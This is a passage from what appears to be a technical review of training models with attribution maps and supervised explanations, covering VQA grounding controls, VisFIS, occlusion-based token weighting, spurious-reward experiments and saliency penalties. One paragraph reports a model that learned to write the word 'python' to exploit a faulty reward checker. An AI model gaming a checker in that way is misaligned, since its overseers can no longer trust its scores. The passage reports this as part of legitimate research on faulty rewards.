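HINT penalises the model when these scores rank the regions differently from human attention maps, which record the parts of a blurred picture that people chose to sharpen. SCR penalises the model when the correct answer responds more to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when a wrong answer responds more than the correct answer does to the most influential region.

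Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points, and their inventors attributed the gain to better use of the image. Wu and Mooney reported that after training, a wrong answer was more sensitive than the correct one to the key object in only about 20% of cases. SCR's loss penalises such cases, so the figure shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing controls. They fine-tuned UpDn, the model that both methods build on, with human cues, inverted cues (one minus the human score) and random cues. The random cues either stayed fixed or changed on every pass through the data. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is the ordinary version of the benchmark, in which the common answers stay the same.

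| Method | Cues | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | none | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT | human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT | inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT | random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT | random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR | human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR | inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR | random, fixed | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
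| SCR | random, changing | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without cues | none | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Neither method's test accuracy differed significantly between its versions. A model trained with human cues and one trained with substitutes were also both right or both wrong on 89 to 92% of the test questions. For a model trained with human cues and the original UpDn, that figure was 84 to 86%. The information in the human cues therefore contributed almost nothing to the overall gain.

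Nearly all of the gain came from yes-or-no questions. "Yes" is the more common answer in the test set, so any disturbance that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" helps. HINT raised accuracy on these questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human cues and to 66.9% with fixed random ones. On the large group of questions whose answers are neither yes-or-no nor numerical, accuracy hardly changed, going from 47.2% to 47.5% with human cues and 46.9% with random ones. Training accuracy, however, fell by 8 to 14 points with every version of HINT and SCR, and accuracy on VQAv2, where the tendency to answer "no" is useful, fell by 3 to 5 points.

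To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues designed a penalty that uses neither cues nor attribution scores:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(P,\,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P,\,0).$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The first term moves the predictions $P$ towards the correct answer $y$. The second pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9% on the test, slightly more than with HINT and human cues, and lost less training accuracy.

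The human cues may still have had some effect, even though the totals were equal. SCR scored 70.3% on yes-or-no questions and 48.0% on questions with other kinds of answer when trained with human cues, compared with 74.7% and 45.1% with random cues. These differences cancel out in the total. They may be noise, since Shrestha and colleagues tested significance only for all questions together, but they may also mean that human cues helped slightly on the questions where the picture matters most.

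Human cues also led to the best grounding (reliance on the relevant part of the picture), though it was still poor. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the highest gradient score was among the three people had marked as most relevant. For 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, it was not, and the versions with substitute cues did worse. This measure uses the same plain gradient as the training loss, so it could miss a region the model used if its gradient had saturated.

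The benchmark also limits what these experiments can show. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found that UpDn answered 36% of VQA-CPv2 questions correctly with bad grounding and 14% correctly with good grounding. A model can therefore improve its grounding on such a test and gain little accuracy. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, note that researchers commonly report a model at the epoch where its accuracy on the VQA-CP test set is highest, a practice they call flawed but also followed themselves. This makes it easy to stop training just when a penalty has weakened the model's old habits by the amount that gives the best test accuracy.

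A failed control thus shows that the content of the maps did not cause the reported gain, though the maps might still help with a different loss or on a different test. If random targets work as well as human ones, errors in the targets do not reduce accuracy, because training does not use the information in them.

### A method that depends on its cues

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) designed *VisFIS* to pass the control. It adds four terms to the ordinary loss. The first trains the model to answer correctly when it receives only the regions that people marked as important, and the second trains it to be uncertain when it receives only the others. The third shrinks the attribution scores of unimportant regions, and the fourth makes the whole attribution map resemble the human one. Only the last two terms use attribution scores, while the first two use the human marks to hide parts of the picture.

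Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, and on GQA and VQA-HAT, which use photographs. For each dataset they made an out-of-distribution test set, with a different balance of answers from the training set. They chose their settings on separate data that resembled the training set. The table gives percentage accuracy on the out-of-distribution test sets.

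| Training method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random regions | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS clearly passes this test. On all three datasets, it beat ordinary training when given human cues and did worse than ordinary training when given random ones. On CLEVR-XAI it also raised accuracy on questions that resembled the training data, from 71.4% to 72.8%. Shrestha and colleagues had proposed such a gain as a sign of real grounding, because a model that only stops relying on learned shortcuts should lose accuracy on those questions.

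The 10.5-point gap between human and random cues on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of the human ones. Random cues often train the model to answer when the relevant object is hidden, or to be uncertain when it is visible, and this lowered accuracy to 3.5 points below ordinary training. A better comparison is the run that hid random regions and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway, without any human marks. VisFIS beat that run by 4.7 points.

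HINT and SCR gained little or nothing in these tests. Ying and colleagues tested both methods on VQA-HAT without yes-or-no and counting questions, and both performed slightly worse than ordinary training. This fits the finding that the methods' earlier success came from yes-or-no questions.

The form of the loss also seems to matter. One VisFIS term and HINT both train the model's map to resemble the human one, but the VisFIS term compares the directions of the two maps as vectors, while HINT compares rankings of the regions. On CLEVR-XAI, the VisFIS term used alone reached 41.6%, and HINT reached 38.0%.

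Ying and colleagues then asked when a map that resembles a human one goes with a correct answer. They grouped 4 million predictions by the faithfulness of their maps, which they measured by keeping or removing the highest-scoring regions and recording how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful maps, answers were correct about 90% of the time when the map was closest to the human one and about 12.5% of the time when it was furthest from it. Among the least faithful maps, resemblance to the human map had almost no relation to correctness. This is a correlation, and easy questions could produce both good maps and right answers.

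The VisFIS results show why plausibility, or agreement with human maps, is a poor target by itself. The complete method had the highest accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, but its maps matched the human ones less well than the ordinary model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.29. Measures of right reasoning also didn't help predict which models would do well on the shifted test. Accuracy on familiar data alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted data, and adding three of these measures lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.85.

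Ying and colleagues compared the plain gradient with expected gradients and with several methods that remove regions of the picture, including SHAP, a method from game theory. Each had a similar amount of computation during training. To their surprise, the plain gradient produced the most accurate models, possibly because the other methods estimate their scores from samples, and limited computation allows only a few samples per picture. Whatever the reason, a score that explains a finished model better is not necessarily better to train on.

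The control tested the human cues, not the gradient scores. Ying and colleagues replaced the target that the scores had to match but calculated the scores the same way in both runs. Passing the control therefore shows that the human cues contained useful information and that training could use it. The result also shows a drawback, which is that a method able to learn from good cues will learn from bad ones too.

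### Weighting tokens by occlusion

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replaced the scores themselves. Their method, counterfactual importance weighting, trains language models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Pattern matching finds up to ten spans in each solution, such as a calculation or a sentence. The method covers one span at a time with padding tokens and measures the fall in the log probability of the final answer:

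$$I(s)=\log P(a\mid x,r)-\log P(a\mid x,r_{-s}),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $r$ the reasoning, $a$ the answer and $r_{-s}$ the reasoning with span $s$ covered. It rescales these scores within each solution to values $\hat I$ between 0 and 1 and gives every token in the span the same weight,

$$w=0.5+3.5\,\hat I(s).$$

Tokens outside any span get a weight of 1, and tokens in the final answer get 1.5.

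Khandoga and colleagues compared runs that used the measured weights, equal weights (ordinary DAPO), a random weight between 0.5 and 4 for each token, or weights with $\hat I$ replaced by $1-\hat I$. The table gives percentage accuracy after 500 steps, with the standard deviation over three runs. The last column is the p-value for the gain from using measured weights instead of equal ones.

| Model | Measured | Equal | Random | Inverted | p |
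|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 81.9 ± 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.5 | 0.13 |

Measured weights gave the highest accuracy and inverted weights the lowest for all three models. The gains are small, about 10 to 14 more correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant. When Khandoga and colleagues compared accuracy over all of training instead of at the end, the gains were significant for both Qwen models but not for Llama. Measuring the weights made training 32 to 74% slower. The method did not help on a set of programming tasks, where its best checkpoint reached 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary DAPO.

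The random run is a poor match for the method. Measured weights are constant within a span, so a whole calculation can count eight times as much as the sentence before it. Random weights vary from token to token and largely average out. A single random weight has a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.01. For the average over a span of $n$ tokens, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{4-0.5}{\sqrt{12\,n}},$$

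which is 0.23 for 20 tokens. Nearly all spans of that length get an average weight between 1.8 and 2.7, so the random run treats them much as ordinary DAPO does, with some noise added. Its results show that noise at the level of single tokens doesn't help. They can't show whether emphasising some whole spans at random would have helped, which would need a run that shuffles the measured weights among the spans of a solution.

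Ordinary DAPO, the equal-weights run, also has a different average weight. It uses 1, while the measured weights average about 2.4, judging from the shares of total weight that Khandoga and colleagues report for high-scoring and low-scoring tokens. The random run is a closer match, with an average of 2.25, although the optimisers people normally use for language models rescale the gradient and so cancel most of a constant factor.

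Inversion is a better control because it keeps the same spans and a constant weight within each one. Accuracy was 1.4 to 2.5 points lower with inverted weights than with measured ones. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that their scores capture "genuine causal structure". The result supports only the weaker claim that the ranking of spans is related to something useful for training. Inverting the weights would probably also lower accuracy for a method that favoured calculations over headings without measuring anything.

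Span length could be part of the explanation. Longer spans tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.56). They contain more reasoning, but covering them also inserts a longer run of padding, and the model's original training never included padding in the middle of a passage. Inversion moves weight from long spans to short ones, so it cannot separate the effects of length and importance.

One of their worked examples shows how wrong individual weights can be. The problem asks how many of 36 dishes Oliver can eat if he avoids mango. Of nine spans, the calculation of how many dishes contain fresh mango scored highest, at 806. The opening phrase about breaking the problem down step by step came third, at 387, and the final subtraction, $36-10+2=28$, came last, at 102. By the formula above, the opening phrase gets a weight of 1.9 and the subtraction that produces the answer gets 0.5.

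Khandoga and colleagues say the subtraction scores low because it is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. But the answer, 28 dishes, also appears in the next sentence of the solution, so it stays visible when padding covers the subtraction. Occlusion fails here as it did with the two disease signs. Any real gains in accuracy came from weights that contained such errors.

### Rewards that contain no information

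Substitutes can also greatly raise accuracy by themselves. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with random rewards, set by a coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. A researcher who compared a model trained with a new reward only with the untrained model could easily have credited that reward with a gain that random rewards would also have produced. The same random rewards had little effect on the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models or lowered it.

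Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much one batch can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60 but a token at 0.010 only to 0.012, so training favours what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solutions as computer code, and its answers are more often right when it does, even though it can't run the code. Random rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

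In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too weak to teach the model anything useful, although it makes the outputs less varied. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It never did so on a newer set of problems. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement on freshly generated arithmetic problems.

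Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of one OLMo model, saved shortly before and after the start of a training stage with more task-focused data. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With rollouts from the earlier version, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 respectively.

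The result of a random control therefore depends on the starting model, and it also varies greatly between runs. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, accuracy started at 13.5% and the best of 16 runs finished at 80%. In the conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards as a routine check.

Khandoga and colleagues randomised only the weights and kept the rewards correct in all their runs, so their random run could not have fully reproduced the coin-toss effect. Random weights did not clearly improve either Qwen model, and measured weights improved Llama by about as much as they improved the Qwen models. Nothing suggests that the result is specific to Qwen, but three runs per model are few for measuring differences of about one point.

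Another limitation of random substitutes is that a pipeline that tolerates them may still be vulnerable to a systematic error, such as an artifact that always overrates the same phrase. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python" lowered accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model learned to write the word. Random weights resemble the reversed rewards, whereas the artifact is closer to the faulty checker, though its damage should be smaller because a positive weight cannot turn a penalty into a reward.

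## Experiments on whether a corrected map means a better model

People who train with attribution penalties assume that moving the scores onto the right features also makes the model rely on those features, so that it performs better when a shortcut stops working. Researchers test this by training a model until its map looks right and then evaluating it on data where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. The attribution method used to check the map matters, because training can improve the scores used in the loss while the model keeps relying on the same features.

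### Crosses, boxes and chest X-rays

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) began with a task in which a network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two, which could appear anywhere. Each of the 500 training pictures also contained a small box, at the bottom left if there was one cross and at the bottom right if there were two. In the validation and test pictures, the box was on the opposite side, so a network that used only the box would get every answer wrong.

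They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with ten random seeds for each method. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a network that follows the reversed box scores 0.

Two of the methods penalise the gradient outside a mask of the relevant region. One is the right-for-the-right-reasons loss of Ross and colleagues, or RRR. The other is GradMask, which Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, had introduced with outlines of lesions as masks, reporting gains of 1 to 3% in test accuracy. With two classes, the gradient that RRR penalises works out as

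$$\nabla\big(\log p_0+\log p_1\big)=(p_1-p_0)\,\nabla(z_0-z_1),$$

where $p$ stands for the probabilities and $z$ for the logits. GradMask penalises $\nabla(z_0-z_1)$ without the factor in front. RRR therefore has almost no effect on pictures where the network is undecided, while GradMask acts on those too.

The next two methods use the mask without any attribution score. Activation matching, which Viviano and colleagues call ActDiff, shows the network each picture twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the difference between the two sets of internal activations $o$:

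$$L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\big\rVert_2 .$$

In the adversarial training used here, a second network learns to detect from the classifier's activations whether the picture was shuffled, and the classifier learns to prevent this. This method is different from adversarial training on inputs altered to raise the loss. As a control, Viviano and colleagues trained a classifier on the shuffled pictures alone.

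They evaluated maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. From each map they kept as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contained, then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of them. This overlap is 1 for a perfect match.

On the crosses, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0. Networks trained with activation matching or adversarial training learned the task, though adversarial training converged with difficulty. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across all seeds, networks with better maps also had higher AUCs. The control was a partial exception, since it generalised well even though its maps still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask can also respond to similar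 shapes outside it.

The first medical task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, and in the test 90% came from NIH. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from either the front or the back. In training, 90% of the images with pneumonia showed one view, and the test reversed this. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the disease. The table gives the AUC and the overlap for the plain gradient.

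| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pictures only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the pneumonia task, activation matching raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell for all three attribution methods. GradMask produced the best map but performed no better than chance. In the heart task, activation matching and GradMask improved both measures, but the control had the highest AUC even though its gradient map was no better. When the shortcut was absent, GradMask still raised the overlap in the heart task from 0.48 to 0.55, while the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. Viviano and colleagues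 conclude that a map is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

The GradMask result on pneumonia is less negative than it looks, because the better map may reflect a real change in the network. An AUC of 0.20 means that the shortcut was misleading the network, and 0.49 is what we would expect from a network that had stopped using the shortcut and learned nothing useful in its place.

The overlap figures are also hard to interpret. If a mask covers a fraction $p$ of the image, a random selection of the same size overlaps it by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 for a mask covering a tenth of the image and 0.33 for one covering half. The pneumonia maps may therefore be only slightly better than random, in which case their overlap scores are unlikely to correlate with anything.

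On both medical tasks, the best penalty strength found for RRR was the lowest allowed, 0.0001. Its results come from a network with almost no penalty, so they provide little evidence about whether correcting the map helps.

The settings also cast doubt on the success of activation matching. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller values of $\lambda$, the search chose about $10^{-12}$ for the pneumonia task, and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. A term multiplied by $10^{-12}$ should contribute almost nothing to an update, although they suspect that even tiny penalties have a strong effect here because the masks are small. The learning rate, about 600 times lower in this run than in ordinary training, seems a likelier cause of the improvement. If so, the masks may have contributed little to the best-known example of a model that improved while its map got worse.

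The methods also needed validation data in which the shortcut was reversed. When the validation data had the same shortcut as the training data and $\lambda$ was set to 1, all the methods scored between 0.33 and 0.43 on the pneumonia test, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. GradMask kept its advantage in the heart task, however, scoring 0.74 against 0.64.

### Training towards poor masks

If better maps don't go with better performance, the masks may be at fault. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad masks make a model worse, and proposes ALIGN, a method that learns its own masks. A small second network, the masker, learns to mark a region of each image from which the classifier can recognise the correct class, while the classifier's prediction from the rest of the image is uncertain. The classifier learns to make its Grad-CAM map match the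 mask. Training alternates between the two networks.

Their theory compares three idealised models, which use the whole image, exactly the relevant object, or only part of the object. The second reacts less than the first when the background changes, and it can predict at least as well as the third because it has more information. One of the supporting results is false as stated. It says that if the labels stay equally common, the mean squared error changes by at most four times the change in the model's average output. Suppose the label is always 0, and the model outputs 0 on every training image but 1 on half the test images and −1 on the other half. The average output stays at 0, yet the error rises from 0 to 1. The result does hold if one compares outputs image by image, since for outputs $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1

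$$\big|(a-y)^2-(b-y)^2\big|=|a-b|\,|a+b-2y|\le 4\,|a-b| .$$

The larger gap is that the theory assumes a model that does not use the background. Training only removes the background from the Grad-CAM map, and the question is whether the model also stops using it.

In their first experiment, Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside a mask and measured how accurately already-trained classifiers recognised what was left. Masks from ALIGN preserved accuracy better than masks from SAM, a general-purpose program that outlines objects without identifying which one matters. The experiment compared the masks as filters at test time and did not involve training on bad ones.

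A second experiment did train on different masks, using four collections of everyday photographs and animal pictures from four locations. Accuracy averaged over these eight sets was 82.8% without map guidance, 82.1% with SAM masks and 84.2% with ALIGN. Masks made from each pixel's brightness, which has no particular connection with the object, gave 82.4%. Hong and colleagues write that SAM and brightness masks both improved on no guidance, but SAM masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets and did worse than brightness masks on six. This is real but limited evidence that poor masks do harm, and the published figures do not include the spread between runs.

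To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues trained on one photograph collection and tested on another. ALIGN beat the version without guidance in nine of twelve pairings, with differences ranging from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 17. This test did not include SAM masks, so it cannot show whether poor masks do more damage when the data change. They trained on Grad-CAM and also used it to judge the explanations, by checking how predictions changed when they kept or removed the highlighted regions.

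### Other ways of supervising the map

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) compared seven explanation losses on chest X-rays. Each loss penalised the share of the top half of the Grad-CAM map that lay outside boxes radiologists had drawn. The losses differed in the quantity whose gradient Grad-CAM used, such as the difference between two logits or two probabilities. Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks to detect seven conditions, using four penalty strengths.

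Median accuracy hardly changed as the penalty grew, but mean accuracy fell because some networks became much worse. The share of the whole map inside the boxes rose, but the share of the top half inside them, which the loss is meant to raise, fell. The published formula may explain this, because it first converts the map into zeros and ones. That step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training could not act on it. The code perhaps used the continuous scores instead. Losses based on logits gave better-placed maps than losses based on probabilities, which Faruqui and Dubey attribute to saturation. They used only Grad-CAM to judge the maps and had no test set with a changed shortcut, so the study can show how much accuracy is lost with the penalty but not whether the penalty makes a model more robust.

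The earlier result that a common function can be added to every logit has a counterpart for class activation maps (CAMs), which Grad-CAM generalises. A CAM adds up the feature maps $A^c$ of the last layer, using the classifier's own weights for the class. If training adds the same vector $v$ to the weights of both classes, then both maps gain the same pattern:

$$\sum_c (w_{1,c}+v_c)A^c-\sum_c (w_{0,c}+v_c)A^c=\sum_c (w_{1,c}-w_{0,c})A^c .$$

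Training can therefore improve the map for the correct class without changing any prediction.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, used this by supervising the difference between the two maps. They first trained networks to put the correct class's CAM at the edges of the image. In their example pictures, the difference map still highlighted the chest or the area around the eyes. They then compared training on the difference with ordinary CAM supervision, using ten runs each. The AUC for recognising artificial faces from unfamiliar generators rose from 0.602 to 0.651. It fell from 0.786 to 0.770 for detecting fake irises, where runs varied by about 0.09, and from 0.866 to 0.857 for chest X-rays. The better-founded map therefore helped on one task out of three. All the runs used some map supervision, so the comparison does not measure how much map supervision itself helps.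 The study also did not check the results with a second attribution method.

A more basic limit of masks is that they cannot separate a shortcut from an object when both occupy the same pixels. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) tested this on two sets of digits. RRR reached 99.0% accuracy on Decoy MNIST, where the misleading clue is a square in the corner, but only 0.1% when the clue was the colour of the digit itself. The paper's own method trains the model's CAM to match maps from a model that links images with text, and for the coloured digits these maps were reduced to thin outlines. This method reached 96.2% on Decoy MNIST and 64.9% on the coloured digits. The paper shows the resulting maps only with CAM, the same saliency method used in training.

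There is also some evidence on the reverse question, whether changing the model changes the map. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs where neckties were a misleading clue. Several methods that reduce bias without using a map also reduced the scores in the necktie region, according to both layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Changing only the threshold for classifying a face as smiling made the predictions fairer but left the maps unchanged. A map can therefore reflect a real change in the model, but predictions can also become fairer without such a change.

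### Training on one score and measuring with another

A more direct way to test whether a correction is real is to measure it with a method that training did not use. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) did this on Decoy MNIST in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, penalising the plain gradient on the grey squares, the Grad-CAM score, or both. The table shows the percentage of the square that each attribution method still marked as important, averaged over five runs. LIME hides random parts of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction.

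| Judged by | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |

The correction transferred completely from the plain gradient to integrated gradients, which is built from the same gradients. About a third of the Grad-CAM score and half of the LIME score remained. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the remainder as continued reliance on the squares. The accuracy of 98.8% suggests otherwise, since the network reached the same accuracy when trained without any squares. LIME may overestimate the squares' importance, and the measure may add to this because it rescales every map to its own maximum, so weak scores can still count as important.

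On photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches, a Grad-CAM penalty improved the map but not the accuracy. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) found that the penalty reduced the highlighted share of the patches from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, from 33.2% to 11.9% with the plain gradient, and from 63.6% to 34.7% with LIME. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The networks may have switched to another shortcut, since one penalised network's map highlighted the dark corners of a photograph.

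Transfer between methods is much weaker in text. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews while aligning its scores with the words that justified each label. They tried three kinds of score: attention in the top layer, attention rollout (which combines the attention of all layers), and gradient times input. They judged each model with all three and with others such as ALTI and DecompX, which trace how information from each word moves through the network.

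The table gives the plausibility of the scores, where 100 means every marked word ranks above every unmarked one and 50 is chance. The last two rows give F1, a measure of classification accuracy, on familiar reviews and on longer reviews from another source. In joint training, the settings favoured accurate classification. In constrained training, the explanation loss had to stay close to its lowest achievable value. All figures are averages over 15 seeds.

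| Judged by | No guidance | Attention, joint | Attention, constrained | Rollout, constrained | Gradient times input, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 | 64.8 |
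| F1, familiar reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| F1, other source | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 75.8 |

Joint training on attention more than doubled the plausibility of the attention scores and changed little else. When each layer was examined separately, only the top layer's scores had become more plausible. The lower layers mix information between words before it reaches the top layer, so the top layer can attend to the position of a word like "brilliant" while using information that came from other words.

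This model also did better on the unfamiliar reviews, though much of the average gain came from fewer runs going badly wrong. Ferreira and colleagues found little sign with the other methods that the model had learned to rely on the right words, although the attention scores alone suggested that it had.

The improvement from constrained training on rollout did transfer to every other method, because raising rollout scores requires changes throughout the network. But this training lowered F1 on both kinds of review. With gradient times input, joint training barely raised even the score it was trained on, from 50.7 to 53.8, and constrained training gave very uneven results on the unfamiliar reviews. Plausibility also did not predict which models would do well on new data. The study covers one language model and one task, but its results contradict the simple view that relying more on the marked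 words makes a model more robust.

### Amplification and wrong masks

Most of these experiments include a run without map supervision, which is needed to test for amplification. In the attention experiment, training made the scores look much more like human judgment, while other methods detected almost no change in what the model used. The scores therefore became a worse guide to the model, which is close to amplification, but the distortion came from the training target rather than from the growth of an artifact already in the scores.

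A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Constrained training on rollout lowered F1 by three points, perhaps because the model stopped using helpful words that the annotations left out. A mismatch between map and mask can also come from the model, the attribution method or the mask. Viviano and colleagues knew where the shortcut was in the crosses because they had put it there. In the X-rays, the mask is a circle that only approximates the relevant region, and the two hospitals' images may also differ inside it.

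Some masks are systematically wrong. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) describes this problem in masks used to train detectors of AI-edited images. The mask shows where someone asked for an edit, but the editing program can leave faint traces outside that area. A detector trained on the mask therefore learns to treat some altered pixels as real.

Friedrich and colleagues tested how much the masks matter by replacing them with arbitrary ones on Decoy MNIST. RRR's gain in accuracy fell from 19.9 points to 3.3. A penalty based on influence functions raised accuracy by 20.2 points with correct masks and lowered it by 22.1 with arbitrary ones, so the model learned from the bad masks too. A third method, CDEP, penalises the contribution of a region as it passes through the network. It gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, which suggests that its success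 depended little on where the masks were.

Fixed masks also prevent the feedback loop that would make an artifact grow. A wrong mask repeats the same error at every step, regardless of what the model has learned. In ALIGN, by contrast, the classifier and the masker shape each other. If the classifier first learns to recognise a boat by the water, the masker can reduce its own loss by marking the water, and the classifier then learns to concentrate its map there. Hong and colleagues train the classifier alone at first to avoid unstable early masks, but this could also give a shortcut time to form. They did not plant a known shortcut to test whether the loop strengthens it.

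## Maps used as masks and as labels

Researchers can also use attribution maps to choose which parts of an input a model sees during training, or as labels for a second model. An error in the map then hides a useful part of the input or trains the second model on a wrong label. When a map is supposed to outline an object, researchers can measure these errors directly by comparing the map with an outline drawn by a person.

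### Hiding the low-scoring features

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted cleaner gradient maps without asking anyone to mark features. For each batch of examples, their method ranks the input features by the gradient of the model's output. It replaces the lowest-ranked features with random values to make a second copy $\tilde X$ of each input $X$, runs the model on both copies and minimises

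$$L=\ell\big(f(X),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

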